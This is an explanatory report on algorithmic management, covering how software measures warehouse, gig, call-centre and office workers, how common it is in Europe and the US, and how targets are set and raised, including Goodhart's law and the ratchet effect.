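# AI systems that set and enforce targets for human workers

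## What algorithmic management is and where it is used

Algorithmic management is the use of software for managerial tasks, such as assigning work, setting pay, and monitoring, evaluating and disciplining workers. *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (De Micheli, Dente and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, dates research on the subject from a 2015 paper on how the ride-hailing company Uber manages its drivers. Warehouses, banks, call centres and transport companies now use similar software to manage ordinary employees.

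Much of this software does not use artificial intelligence (AI). The OECD counts software with or without AI as algorithmic management in *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), as does the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in *Algorithmic management and digital monitoring of work*. Other writers reserve the term for self-learning systems that make decisions and carry them out. De Micheli and colleagues define it as a use of AI, although the survey figures they report come from questions about computer programs of any kind. The broad definition is more useful here, because a simple program can set a target and penalise a worker for missing it as effectively as a sophisticated one.

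*How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* lists fifteen managerial uses that the OECD drew up for a survey of employers. Four involve instruction: allocating schedules, allocating activities, assigning clients to workers and telling workers how to do a task. Seven involve monitoring: tracking the completion of work, working time, speed, location, the content or tone of calls and emails, fatigue, and health and safety. The other four involve evaluation: setting targets, rewarding good performance, sanctioning poor performance and keeping a leaderboard.

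### Advice, automatic decisions and learning

De Micheli and colleagues distinguish AI-assisted, AI-augmented and AI-automated management by how much of a manager's job the system takes over. A dashboard that shows each worker's output is AI-assisted, because the supervisor still makes the judgement. A scheduling tool that drafts next week's shifts for a manager to approve is AI-augmented, and a platform that assigns deliveries without a dispatcher is AI-automated. They find that most systems in European workplaces assist or augment a manager. But approval can become a formality, since a supervisor who starts a shift with thirty recommended warnings, each with a figure attached, may well sign them all.

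A system's decision rule may be written by someone at the firm or learned from data. A written rule, such as "warn anyone whose rate stays under 90 for two weeks", stays the same until someone rewrites it. A learned model is a statistical program that engineers fit to past records, perhaps to predict how many parcels a driver can deliver on a given route. When they refit it to newer records, its output can change even though nobody decided to make the job harder. Fixed rules can take effect automatically and learned models may only advise managers, so a system's sophistication is a poor guide to its power over workers. Sophistication does affect how the law treats a system. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act does not cover tools outside its definition of AI.

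### From recorded activity to target and back

Systems that set and enforce targets work in a loop. Software records some activity and computes a metric from it, such as units per hour. The employer or the software then sets a target, the level of the metric that a worker must reach to gain a reward or avoid a penalty. Pay, job offers, warnings and dismissals depend on how the metric compares with the target. Workers respond to these consequences, and the software records their response as the next batch of data.

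A warehouse picker, for example, might collect items for customers' orders using a handheld scanner that logs the time and shelf of each item. From this log, software calculates that she picks 88 items an hour. Her target is 95, which the software set based on the pace of the faster pickers at the site last month. After a second week below target, she receives an automated warning. To speed up, she may learn the layout of the shelves and plan a shorter route, or she may stop checking boxes for damage, which takes time and isn't logged. Either way, her rate rises to 97. If enough of her colleagues do the same, the software uses the month's faster rates to set the next target at 99.

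Units per hour is a proxy, a metric that stands in for something the employer values but cannot observe directly. A warehouse owner wants something closer to correct, undamaged orders at low cost, picked by people who will still be fit to work next year. A picker can raise her units per hour by planning a shorter route or by skipping checks on the boxes, and the log looks the same either way. The shorter route is improvement, because it also serves what the owner wants. Skipping the checks is gaming, because it raises only the metric.

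### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target. Charles Goodhart, an economist then at the Bank of England, proposed the idea in a 1975 article on British monetary policy. Governments wanted to steer the economy by controlling the quantity of money, and they relied on statistical relationships that had held in the past. Goodhart warned that any such regularity tends "to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Banks and borrowers had produced the old pattern when nobody was using it to control them, and its use for control gave them reason to change their behavior.

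The wording most people quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came more than twenty years later, from another field. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern used it in 1997 in *‘Improving ratings’*, a paper on the auditing of British universities, drawing on an earlier chapter about accountability by Keith Hoskin. One of Strathern's examples was the degree class. The more a good class is expected, the less well it distinguishes between students.

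Strathern's statement is absolute, while Goodhart's describes only a tendency. Goodhart's is the safer claim about workplaces, because some targets do get more of the wanted work done. How unreliable a metric becomes depends on how easily workers can raise it without doing more of that work, which varies a lot between jobs. A warehouse picker can skip a check more easily than she can fake a scan.

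### What software changed

Targets for measured output are much older than computers. Under a piece rate, the employer pays a fixed sum for each unit a worker produces. Around 1900 Frederick Taylor and other engineers timed factory workers with stopwatches to fix how long each operation should take. By the 1990s call centres had telephone systems that logged the length of every call, and managers set targets for it. *The Perverse and the Reverse*, a lecture at Gresham College, includes a story, told as a warning about choosing the wrong measure, of a financial company that gave its helpline agents a set number of minutes per query and tied bonuses to it. The agents soon learned to hit the number fairly accurately. This is an anecdote about one company, but the company's system had every part of the picker's loop except the automatic update.

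To begin with, software let employers measure more workers for more of the time. An engineer with a stopwatch could study one bench for an afternoon, and workers knew when the engineer was there. The scanner that shows a warehouse picker where to walk also times her all day, at almost no extra cost. Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*, connect the change to the spread of personal computers from the 1980s, which gave employers digital tools to capture and analyse data on their workers.

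Software also made individual targets possible. It can compute a separate target for each person, route or shift and revise it overnight, whereas setting a rate by time study took so long that one rate usually had to apply to everyone on the same operation for months.

Finally, the system can penalize a worker without a person deciding to. A foreman who saw a bad week had to decide whether to act, and might have known that a machine had broken down or that the worker had been ill. A program can withhold the next job or close an account as soon as a metric crosses a set threshold, and it accounts for the broken machine only if someone has entered that fact in a form it can use.

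### How common it is

Estimates of the share of European firms that used algorithmic management in 2024 range from about one in seven to four in five. Most of that gap comes from differences in who answered the surveys and what counted as using it.

The highest figures are the OECD's. Between June and August 2024 its survey reached mid-level managers at 6,047 firms with 20 or more employees in six countries. A firm counted as a user if it had any of the fifteen tools. By that test 90% of firms in the United States qualified, 81% in France, 78% in both Germany and Spain, 76% in Italy and 40% in Japan. The rates by type of tool differ far more:

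| Type of tool | United States | France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | about 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Monitoring | about 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Evaluation, including targets | about 90% | 35% | 11% |

The OECD attributes its high totals to its broad definition, which includes software that collects data on workers without processing it. A firm counts as a user even if it only has a program for allocating shifts. But more than three-quarters of the US managers reported ten or more of the fifteen tools, while most European firms had three to five. Across the six countries, fewer firms had a tool to sanction poor performance (14%) than one to reward good performance (23%).

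The use of individual tools shows the same contrast between Europe and the United States. De Micheli and colleagues report that 44% of European firms use software to track working time, 15% to track the speed of work, and 6% to track the content or tone of conversations and emails. In the United States, 55% of firms monitor workers' conversations, according to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a summary of the OECD survey by TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD.

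The lowest figure comes from the EU's agency for safety and health at work, which surveyed establishments with as few as five employees in the same year and found algorithmic management in 14.5% of those in the EU. Its figure for Germany is 16.5%, compared with the OECD's 78%. De Micheli and colleagues think the wording explains much of this gap, because they consider the OECD's question broader. The agency's interviewers asked about machines, systems or computers that monitor performance, while the OECD's asked about software that partly or fully automates the monitoring. The agency's average is also lower because it included very small workplaces, and large companies were about twice as likely as the smallest ones to use such systems.

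A newer European Commission poll, the Flash Eurobarometer published in October 2026, covered small and medium-sized companies and "mid-caps", the next size up. It found that 42% used AI or algorithmic management and another 21% planned to, according to EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026). The 42% is a poor estimate of how many firms manage people by software, because the most common use was customer service, at 47%, while performance monitoring was at 36%. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports the 36% as a share of companies already using the tools, but EUbusiness does not make clear what the 36% is a share of. If The Brussels Times is right, about 15% of all the surveyed firms monitor performance this way, which is close to the safety agency's figure. About 90% of companies said that people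 take the decisions, and only 2% of decisions were fully automated. These figures are based on employers' descriptions of their own practice, and the poll's definition includes tools that only make recommendations.

Surveys of workers can measure exposure to these tools more directly than the employer surveys, because a firm that owns a tool may apply it to only a tenth of its staff. Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, interviewed more than 36,600 people face to face in 35 countries for its 2024 survey, according to its *Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector (%)* (2026). In Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), 19% of EU employees report that a computer program monitors their performance, 18% that one allocates their tasks and 10% that one determines their working hours. These employees say more often than others that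 performance targets set their pace, and they report more job strain.

De Micheli and colleagues' study for the Parliament uses the same survey but puts the share of exposed workers at 42.3%. This is hard to reconcile with the shares of 19, 18 and 10%, which could add up to 42% only if hardly anyone reported more than one of the three, so the study probably counted weaker answers as a yes. Its breakdown is still useful for seeing where the software is used. Exposure was highest in financial services (69%) and transport (56%), and clerical workers reported more of it than machine operators did. People in elementary occupations, the least skilled jobs, were well below average at 25%. A bank clerk would be at least as typical an example as the warehouse picker usually cited in public debate.

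Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues ran the largest of the worker surveys, interviewing 70,316 people by telephone across all 27 EU countries in late 2024 and early 2025. The survey measures digital monitoring separately from algorithmic management. Digital tools recorded the working hours of 37% of workers, and software automatically allocated the working time of 24%, more than double Eurofound's figure for what appears to be nearly the same measure. The survey also comes closest to counting people under software-enforced targets. About 9% of EU workers were in a group characterised by both digital monitoring of their activity and automatic evaluation, in which software assesses performance and rewards or penalises it. Another 2% were subject to every form of monitoring and algorithmic management in the survey.

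The practice is far more common among people who find remote work through online platforms. Eurofound and the European Labour Authority collected almost 4,000 responses from such workers in 15 EU countries, and Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026) reports that 78% had their time tracked and 53% their screens or keystrokes. More than 40% worked under a system of warnings for substandard work, and between 20 and 27%, depending on the group, worked under a policy of immediate termination or suspension. More than half of the software developers in the survey worked under the most intensive regime, which combines heavy surveillance, rankings, little choice of task and penalties for poor performance, even though simple, repetitive tasks are the easiest to measure. Eurofound suggests that this is because platforms split professional work into small tasks that software can supervise one at a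 time.

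## How the systems measure work

Every metric starts as something a machine can record, such as a barcode scan, a phone's location or the sound of a call. Software turns the recording into a number by applying rules about what counts as a unit of work and which time to count. Two employers with identical scanners can get different numbers from the same day's work if their rules differ.

### Warehouses: from scan to time off task

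Amazon's warehouses are the best documented case. For *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), Cheon and Erickson followed three online communities of Amazon warehouse workers and interviewed 16 people from 16 US sites. *The 'Injury-Productivity Trade-off'* (2024), a report by majority staff of the US Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, draws on internal company documents and interviews with workers. Amazon calls the report an attempt to twist information to support a false narrative, but the report's definitions of idle time are solid evidence because they come from letters that Amazon and its lawyers sent to Congress.

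A worker starts her shift by scanning the barcode on her badge at a workstation, and the system links her to everything she scans there. Items, shelves, containers and workstations have barcodes too. Each time she scans one, the system logs the worker, the item, the place and the time.

Amazon computes three main metrics from the log. Units per hour, which workers call their rate, is the number of items a worker handles in an hour. Takt time is the average number of seconds between scans. Time off task is based on gaps of several minutes between scans.

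A single breakdown can worsen all three metrics. Suppose a stower, who puts incoming goods on shelves, scans an item every 10 seconds for 50 minutes and then waits 10 minutes for a stopped conveyor. Her rate for the hour is 300 items, when it would have been 360 without the stoppage. Her takt time is 12 seconds, although she never spent more than 10 on an item. The log also has a 10-minute gap, the same as if she had spent that time in the canteen.

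Workers describe the real system in much the same way. One of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees said she gets more "misses" when the conveyor lines go down. A worker told the Senate committee that his average time between scans includes any time he spends stretching, using the toilet or dealing with a faulty machine. Another of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees said a 15-minute break also counts towards the rate, so pickers have to make up the time later.

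Amazon has changed which gaps count as time off task. In 2020 the company told members of Congress that time off task accrued once at least five minutes of unplanned time had passed between scans. By 2024 its lawyers described a two-step calculation. Software first adds up "unknown idle time", when a worker is logged on but inactive, or is logged off for a total of at least 30 minutes without a valid reason. It then logs time off task only for workers with more than an hour of unknown idle time in the shift. A worker whose only idle time in a shift was eight six-minute gaps would have accrued time off task under the older rule but not under the newer one. The workers in Cheon and Erickson's study put the threshold at two to five minutes.

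In France, Amazon also treated very short gaps between scans as a warning sign. *Employee monitoring* (2024), published by the French data protection authority, CNIL, lists three indicators. One flagged gaps of ten minutes or more, and another flagged gaps of one to ten minutes. The third, which Amazon named "Stow Machine Gun", recorded an error when a worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, on the theory that very fast scanning leads to mistakes. A short gap could therefore count against a worker even though it improved her rate. France's highest administrative court found all three indicators lawful in December 2025, but its description of the one-to-ten-minute indicator differed from CNIL's. According to the trade news site PPC Land, the court understood that indicator to cover only the time just before and after scheduled breaks.

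Scanners record some jobs much better than others. Amazon's "direct" tasks, such as stowing, picking and packing, produce a steady stream of scans, while "indirect" tasks produce few or none. Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR* gives moving bins, checking for process errors and training new employees as examples of indirect work in the French warehouses. Cheon and Erickson found that at the US sites, somebody has to enter a labour code by hand to account for such work. Without the code, the time shows up as a gap in scans. One worker who trains others told them, "As far as the computer can tell, looking at my time I'm doing nothing." The system also makes mistakes with work that is easy to track. Scanners log people out without warning, and one worker learned from her managers that the system had recorded an hour of her work as a break. Managers can correct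 such entries if they believe the worker's explanation.

The unit of work is also crude. A popcorn machine and a chocolate bar each count as one pick. A packer near St. Louis told the Senate committee that she had 37 seconds to pack a box, whether it held one item or thirty. Workers complain that the rate ignores information Amazon already has. The company presumably knows how much its goods weigh and when its conveyors stop, so it could adjust each worker's rate for both.

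### Gig platforms: location, time and ratings

Gig platforms track work through an app on the worker's phone instead of a scanner. The app logs each job it offers and whether the worker accepts it, and uses this to calculate an acceptance rate. It records when the worker collects and delivers an order, tracks the phone's location in between, and compares the arrival time with an estimate. Ride-hailing apps can also use the phone's motion sensors to detect hard braking and sudden acceleration. Customers add ratings and complaints. The platform combines some or all of this into a record that can affect which jobs the worker gets next.

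These signals usually don't show why something happened. A driver's acceptance rate falls by the same amount whether they decline a trip because it pays badly or because they have stopped to help at an accident. Hard braking may mean that a driver was careless, or that a child ran into the road.

Delivery times can similarly include delays that the courier did not cause. A courier might accept an order at 12:00, reach the restaurant at 12:08, wait 17 minutes for the kitchen to hand over the food, and deliver it at 12:37, seven minutes after the estimate. If the app shows the customer only that the courier has accepted, collected and delivered the order, the wait makes the courier look slow.

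Meng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Becomes Judgment*, interviewed 17 couriers and 23 customers of food delivery platforms in China about how they read this data. Customers often took a stationary dot on the map as a sign that the courier was dawdling or busy with another order. One customer had criticised a courier who was in fact passing through an area with poor reception. A courier described GPS freezes that make a moving rider appear stopped. Another said that a detour around a blocked road appears on the customer's screen only as a bent line.

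Such misreadings get into the courier's record through ratings and complaints. A customer may base a rating on the same tracking data the company uses, so the rating is not always an independent check on that data. A frozen signal can then count against a courier twice, once as a stop that never happened and again as a complaint about that stop.

Customers were sometimes right, as one courier admitted that some colleagues take on too many orders and follow winding routes as a result. Interviews with 40 people cannot show how often a misreading leads to a bad rating, and Meng and colleagues warn that some of their findings may apply only to China, where complaints can lead to financial penalties for couriers. The courier's wait at the restaurant is easier to record, and one courier asked for a log that would show customers when the courier had arrived at the restaurant and left.

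### Call centres: a score for every call

Judging what a call-center agent said on a call used to require a human listener. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) reports that reviewers typically check less than 5% of calls. Software can check all of them. It records and transcribes each call, and may also run sentiment analysis, which classifies the words or tone of voice as positive or negative. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, then reads the transcript and answers a fixed list of questions, such as whether the agent acknowledged the customer's concern, and the answers add up to a score.

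Co-op Legal Services, a British firm owned by the Co-op retail group, began using an OpenAI system to assess client calls in the late summer or early autumn of 2026. *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls* (Rose, 2026), on the news site Legal Futures, summarises an October Guardian report that drew on a whistleblower and an anonymous member of staff. The system assesses more than 50 aspects of each call about wills, probate and estates, and gives the call a percentage score. Managers receive pass and fail marks, which they use to analyse employees' performance. bdnews24.com's *Co-op Legal Services uses AI to score every customer call* (2026) adds that the system covers dozens of staff and that the firm also uses it partly to raise sales.

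The firm defends the system as quality assurance. It says the tool only supports staff and does not make decisions, and that reviewing every conversation allows better coaching. It told Rose it had received no formal complaints or grievances about the system. The member of staff objected to the change from occasional checks to having "absolutely every word" monitored.

Even if managers make every decision, their review of the marks can easily become a formality. An agent who takes 20 calls a day, each marked on 50 aspects, would collect about 1,000 marks a day. That is far more than a manager could check against the recordings, so most will stand unless the agent disputes them. Neither Rose nor bdnews24.com lists the 50 aspects or explains how they combine into a percentage.

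### How reliable the scores are

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues tested how easily irrelevant details change a language model's marks. They took 3,000 real call transcripts and made altered copies, each with one change that should not affect the result. For example, one copy might change the agent's name from John to Sathya, and another might have a note above the transcript describing the agent as a trainee instead of a senior adviser. A separate model checked that edited transcripts had kept their meaning. The researchers then had 18 language models answer the same yes/no questions about each version and counted how often the answer reversed.

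Between 5.4 and 13.0% of answers reversed. The rate reached 16.4% when the note contained the agent's past scores, which suggests that a mistaken score one month could affect the next month's scores. Instructing the models to be fair helped only modestly. All three researchers worked at Observe.AI, a company that sells call-scoring software, though the result is unfavorable to such products.

At the main rates, one irrelevant change would reverse about three to six marks on a call with 50 marks. If all marks count equally, each is worth two percentage points. The reversal rate counts changes from pass to fail and from fail to pass alike, so some reversals would cancel out in the score. The rate therefore measures how unstable the marks are but cannot show which agents end up with lower scores. A model may also mark an unchanged transcript differently on a second reading, and the rate does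 not subtract those differences. Co-op Legal Services' system may do better or worse than the models in the test.

One of the changes varied the warmth of the agent's phrases, from "I see" to "I am so incredibly sorry to hear that". Mayilvaghanan and colleagues consider this irrelevant if the agent solves the customer's problem equally well. A firm whose callers have recently lost a relative could reasonably disagree, and Co-op Legal Services says it wants its staff to show empathy. But a transcript omits tone of voice, so a model that reads only the transcript may give a stock phrase the same mark as real kindness.

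Mistakes in the transcript come on top of mistakes in the marking. The standard measure is the word error rate, the number of words that the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) compares four companies' automatic speech recognition (ASR) on recordings of English speakers from the Pacific Northwest of the United States, including members of the Yakama, a Native American people:

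| System | Caucasian American | African American | Yakama | ChicanX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 14% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Amazon | 7% | 9% | 12% | 13% |
| Google | 16% | 26% | 23% | 21% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 23% | 35% |
| Mean | 15% | 20% | 21% | 23% |

Amazon's system made the fewest errors for every group, yet its error rate for ChicanX speakers was almost twice its rate for Caucasian Americans. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026) tested recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 129 hours of role-played calls between agents and customers in 14 English accents. Even models that did well on average were much less accurate for some accents than for others. *Connecting the Dots* (2026), which compares speech recognition models in order of release, also reports persistent gaps between standard and minority varieties of English.

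None of these three tests covers a product that employers use to score staff, and all of them count wrong words, not wrong scores. A language model can often work out a garbled word from its context, so an error rate of 20% does not mean that 20% of the marks are wrong. Transcription errors do the most damage where a mark depends on a few exact words. If the software garbles a legally required warning, an agent who gave it may fail that item, and an agent whose accent the software handles badly runs that risk on every call. Sentiment analysis that works from the transcript has the same weakness.

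### Desk work and data labelling

Monitoring software for office work often counts keystrokes and mouse movements, because office work has no natural equivalent of a scan. A typical program divides the day into short intervals, records whether the keyboard or mouse was used in each one, and reports the percentage of active intervals as a score. Some programs also take screenshots. Meta paused its monitoring of employees' keystrokes in the summer of 2026 after staff objected on privacy grounds, according to bdnews24.com.

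Keystrokes are a weaker measure of work than warehouse scans, because a scan normally corresponds to an item that somebody has moved, while a keystroke may contribute nothing. A lawyer who reads a printed contract for 25 minutes and types notes for 35 gets an activity score of 58% for the hour. A colleague who spends the hour retyping a document he could have copied gets 100%. The error also varies by job, since people who mostly read, think or talk will score lower than people who type.

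Data labellers prepare material for training AI, for example by drawing boxes around the cars in a photograph or grading a chatbot's answers. Their work is easy to count because software can log how many items they finish and how long each one takes. To check quality, the software can include items with a known answer or compare each labeller's answers with those of others. These measures work well for cars in clear photographs. When an item is ambiguous, they make labellers look slow if they stop to think and wrong if they notice something the others missed.

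### Random error, systematic bias and missing dimensions

Systematic and random measurement errors do different kinds of harm once pay or discipline depends on the metric. One can write the recorded metric as M = V + b + e, where V is the real level of the activity the metric is meant to count, b is a systematic bias that pushes a worker's number the same way each time, and e is a random error that averages to zero.

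Random error matters most to people close to the target. If the warehouse picker with a target of 95 items an hour has a real pace of 96, her weekly figure will still vary with the routes and items she gets. Assuming this variation follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3, she falls below 95 in about 37% of weeks despite being fast enough. If anyone who misses the target two weeks running gets a warning, and one week's luck doesn't affect the next, she would get one in about 14% of two-week periods. Among 200 pickers like her, about 27 would get undeserved warnings in any such period. Some pickers who really are too slow would also avoid warnings by luck.

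The best argument for scoring every call is that more measurement reduces random error. If an agent would pass 80% of her calls under perfect marking and a reviewer samples five calls a month, her monthly pass rate has a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points, so one month's result is very weak evidence of her performance. With 200 scored calls, the standard deviation falls to about 3 points.

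A larger sample does not reduce bias. If the software mishears the agent's accent and lowers her score by six points on average, it does so over 200 calls as much as over five, and the larger sample makes the wrong number look more trustworthy. A warehouse picker's numbers can be biased by where she works. One of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees, who had helped managers with their data, said that the logs can show people picking from a particular aisle to be 10% slower. A picker who would manage 100 items an hour elsewhere records 90 there and misses a target of 95 every week. The employer can correct this by comparing her only with others in the same aisle, but someone has to look for the pattern first.

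A metric with neither error can still leave out part of the job, as the picker's rate leaves out her checks for damage. A longer log or an adjustment for the aisle would not add that information. The effects of skipped checks appear later in other records, such as customers' returns, where they are hard to trace to a single picker.

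## How targets are set and raised

Once software has computed a metric, the employer has to choose what level is good enough. The employer can add up the time that each motion in a task should take, compare each worker with her co-workers, or use a model to predict how long the task will take. Some targets go up only when a manager changes them, while others go up when workers get faster or the slowest ones leave.

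### Timed motions, co-workers and predictions

An engineered standard works like Taylor's stopwatch studies. An analyst divides a task into motions, such as taping a box or scanning an item, assigns a time to each, and adds an allowance for rest and delays. The packer near St. Louis who had 37 seconds for each box told the Senate HELP Committee that she worked from a card listing the seconds allowed for each part of the job. Amazon expected her to pack 80 boxes an hour, or one every 45 seconds, which left eight seconds a box for anything else. Beating an engineered standard doesn't raise it, because it stays the same until someone times the task again. But it fits badly when the task differs from the one the analyst timed.

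A relative target depends on how other workers perform. It might be 90% of the average rate, or staying out of the slowest 5%. The employer doesn't need to know how long the task should take, and if a broken conveyor slows everyone, the target falls too. But a worker can't be sure during the week what rate she has to reach, and she may miss the target only because her colleagues sped up.

A model can set a separate target for every task. Engineers fit it to past records, using details such as weight, distance and number of items, and the software treats the predicted time as the time allowed. A packer could then get longer for thirty items than for one. But the model predicts how long workers took, which may differ from how long the work takes when they do it properly. If past pickers skipped the checks for damage, the predicted times allow no time for them. If the model predicts the median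 time, workers who carry on as before will miss the target on half their tasks. An employer who wanted them to meet it nine times in ten would have to use a longer time. When engineers refit the model to faster work, the allowed times shrink, as can happen with delivery deadlines when riders speed up.

### Amazon's rate, takt time and idle-time limits

Amazon sets a target for each of the three metrics it computes from scans, according to the Senate committee's majority staff, whose report is mainly about injuries. Most of the levels come from interviews with workers, because Amazon gave the committee little information about them. Workers at sites with robotic shelving reported these hourly rates:

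| Job | Expected units per hour | Seconds per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Stowing items | 220–350 | 10–16 |
| Picking items | 350–450 | 8–10 |
| Packing boxes | 80–250 | 14–45 |
| Sealing small envelopes by machine | 500–600 | 6–7 |

At 600 envelopes an hour, a worker seals 5,400 in a ten-hour shift with an hour's break. A worker's photograph of a warehouse whiteboard also shows the figure 600, and committee staff saw a similar board at a site they toured in Maryland. The targets seem to come from the company centrally rather than from local managers. A spreadsheet from one warehouse compares workers with company benchmarks, and many of its daily goals come from what appear to be central Amazon databases.

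One worker's takt time, the average time between scans, had to be 13 seconds or less, and another's had to be seven. Screenshots of the software that junior managers use to check on slow workers show two targets for stowers, 250 units an hour and a takt time of 12 seconds. One item every 12 seconds is 300 an hour, so the takt target is stricter unless the software leaves some pauses out of the average.

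The limits on idle time are less clear. One worker said more than 30 minutes of time off task in a ten-hour shift led to a written warning at her site. A company record from December 2023 describes a worker with 48 minutes of unknown idle time in one morning, who said he had needed the toilet several times. His manager excused 14 minutes for the walk there and back and gave him a written warning for the other 34. The warning was for idle time, so it did not depend on Amazon's one-hour threshold for time off task.

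The December 2023 warning concerned a single morning, even though Amazon had said in June 2021 that it would average time off task over a longer period. Dave Clark, then head of its retail and logistics business, announced the change, Insurance Journal reported. He said the time-off-task measure was meant mainly to find faults in workers' tools and only secondarily to identify underperforming employees. Averaging makes one bad day matter less. A worker with 40 idle minutes on Monday and 10 on each of the next three days would break a 30-minute daily limit on Monday, but her four-day average would be 17.5 minutes.

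Amazon also uses a relative target. Its lawyers told the committee that it compares each worker's speed over a week with that of others doing the same job at the same site, and that the slowest 5% may face discipline. New workers are exempt for their first 160 hours. If the 5% rule were the only condition, 10 out of 200 stowers would be at risk of discipline every week, however fast they all worked. In 2020 a second condition prevented this, because workers could be disciplined only if they were also at or below half the expected rate. The committee could not establish whether that condition still applies.

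Amazon said in 2022 that it had no quotas, in 2023 that it did not require "specific productivity speeds or targets", and in June 2024 that it had no "fixed quotas". The committee's staff call this a word game, and point to a 2020 letter in which Amazon rejected the word "quota" but described its "target performance expectations" in detail. The 2024 statement is defensible, because the rates vary with the site, the job and the season, and the cut-off for the slowest 5% changes every week. The 2023 statement is much harder to reconcile with software that prompts a manager to check whether a stower knows that her rate is 250. The choice of word also matters legally, because some US states require warehouses to disclose their quotas.

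### Call length at Kaiser Permanente

About 1,000 unionised nurses give medical advice at Kaiser Permanente's call centres. In The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026), seven current and former nurses described a limit of 15 minutes a call. They said that managers routinely criticise nurses who exceed it or call them to a performance meeting, and that call time counts towards a monthly score. A call-centre nurse told KFF Health News about "an unwritten rule" of 12 minutes.

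Kaiser says it does not use average handle time, the mean length of a worker's calls, to assess performance or enforce call-time metrics. But the magazine of National Nurses United, a nurses' union, describes a warning memo in which a manager told a nurse that her calls were too long and too few per hour compared with regional averages. The memo is evidence that at least one manager applied a relative target, but not that Kaiser has such a policy now. Both sides could be right if managers enforce an unwritten limit, which is also harder for a nurse to challenge.

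The nurses' main complaint is that the same 15-minute limit applies to every call. Calls that need an interpreter often take 30 minutes or more, they told The Markup. One nurse, Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, spent over an hour with a suicidal man while she waited for the police to reach him, knowing that the call would distort her average for weeks. After a one-hour call, she would need 90 calls averaging 14.5 minutes to bring her average back down to 15. Another nurse said she had wanted to comfort a woman who had just learned that she had terminal cancer, but held back for fear of a lower score.

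Sanchez had not seen Kaiser fire anyone for long calls. A 2024 public records request to a state regulator turned up no patient complaints about call times, though patients may not know that the nurse is keeping track of time. Nurses said that the pause between calls, once about ten minutes, is now 30 seconds or less when lines are busy. Kaiser also tested an AI tool that rated nurses' empathy and tone of voice. The trial ended in November 2024, after nurses petitioned against it.

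### A relative target can rise when nobody works faster

Suppose five workers produce 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 units an hour, and the employer sets the target at 90% of their average. Anyone below the target leaves, and the employer hires no replacement.

| Round | Workers' output | Average | Target | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80, 90, 100, 110, 120 | 100 | 90 | the worker at 80 |
| 2 | 90, 100, 110, 120 | 105 | 94.5 | the worker at 90 |
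| 3 | 100, 110, 120 | 110 | 99 | nobody |

The target has risen by 10% although no one has changed pace. The worker who produces 90 units kept her job in the first round but lost it in the second. A manager who looked only at the average might conclude that the target had made people more productive, even though total output fell from 500 units an hour to 330.

New hires slow the rise but may not stop it. If the employer replaces each worker who leaves with someone who produces 100 units, the target goes from 90 to 93.6 and then to 95.4, and the worker who produces 90 still leaves. The target rises further if the average excludes newcomers, who tend to be slow. *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision* (Abeler, Huffman and Raymond, 2023) describes an online retailer's warehouse that calculated its standard rates from workers with more than 13 weeks' experience. The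 firm's policy was not to dismiss people for being slow, but slow workers who quit early would have dropped out of the average too.

### The ratchet effect

Workers who know that good results today will raise tomorrow's target have a reason to hold back. Economists call this the ratchet effect and first studied it in planned economies. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) points out that a state planner knows less about what a factory can produce than its managers do. Past output is the obvious evidence for the planner to use. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) models how managers then weigh a higher reward now against a harder target later. A picker faces the same choice when her employer sets her target from her own scans.

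A simple version of the model shows how strong the effect can be. A worker produces y units this period against a target of T. The employer pays her a bonus b for each unit above the target and deducts b for each unit below it. The next target is T + λ(y − T), so it moves by a share λ of the gap between output and target. The worker weights next period's pay by δ, a number between 0 and 1 that is lower if she is impatient or likely to leave.

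Suppose she produces one extra unit today and keeps her later output unchanged. She earns b now. The next target is higher by λ, which costs her λb. The target after that is still higher by λ(1 − λ), the one after that by λ(1 − λ)², and so on. Weighting each cost by how far off it is gives a total of

bλδ[1 + δ(1 − λ) + δ²(1 − λ)² + …] = bλδ / (1 − δ(1 − λ)).

Subtracting this from b leaves the value of the extra unit:

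b(1 − δ) / (1 − δ(1 − λ)).

If λ is 0.5, the extra unit raises the next target by a half, the following one by a quarter and the one after by an eighth. These increases add up to one unit, so a worker who stays long enough gives back everything she gained and benefits only from having the money sooner. If δ is 0.99, the extra unit is worth about 2% of b. A worker with a one in ten chance of leaving before each new target might have a δ of 0.9, which makes the extra unit worth about 18% of b to her.

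High turnover therefore weakens the ratchet effect. An employer whose workers soon leave can raise targets after every good month and lose less output to workers holding back, and some of the people who face the higher target will be new hires. But 18% is still a poor return on extra effort. Only workers who are about to leave can largely ignore the next target. A worker with an even chance of leaving before it takes effect keeps two-thirds of the bonus.

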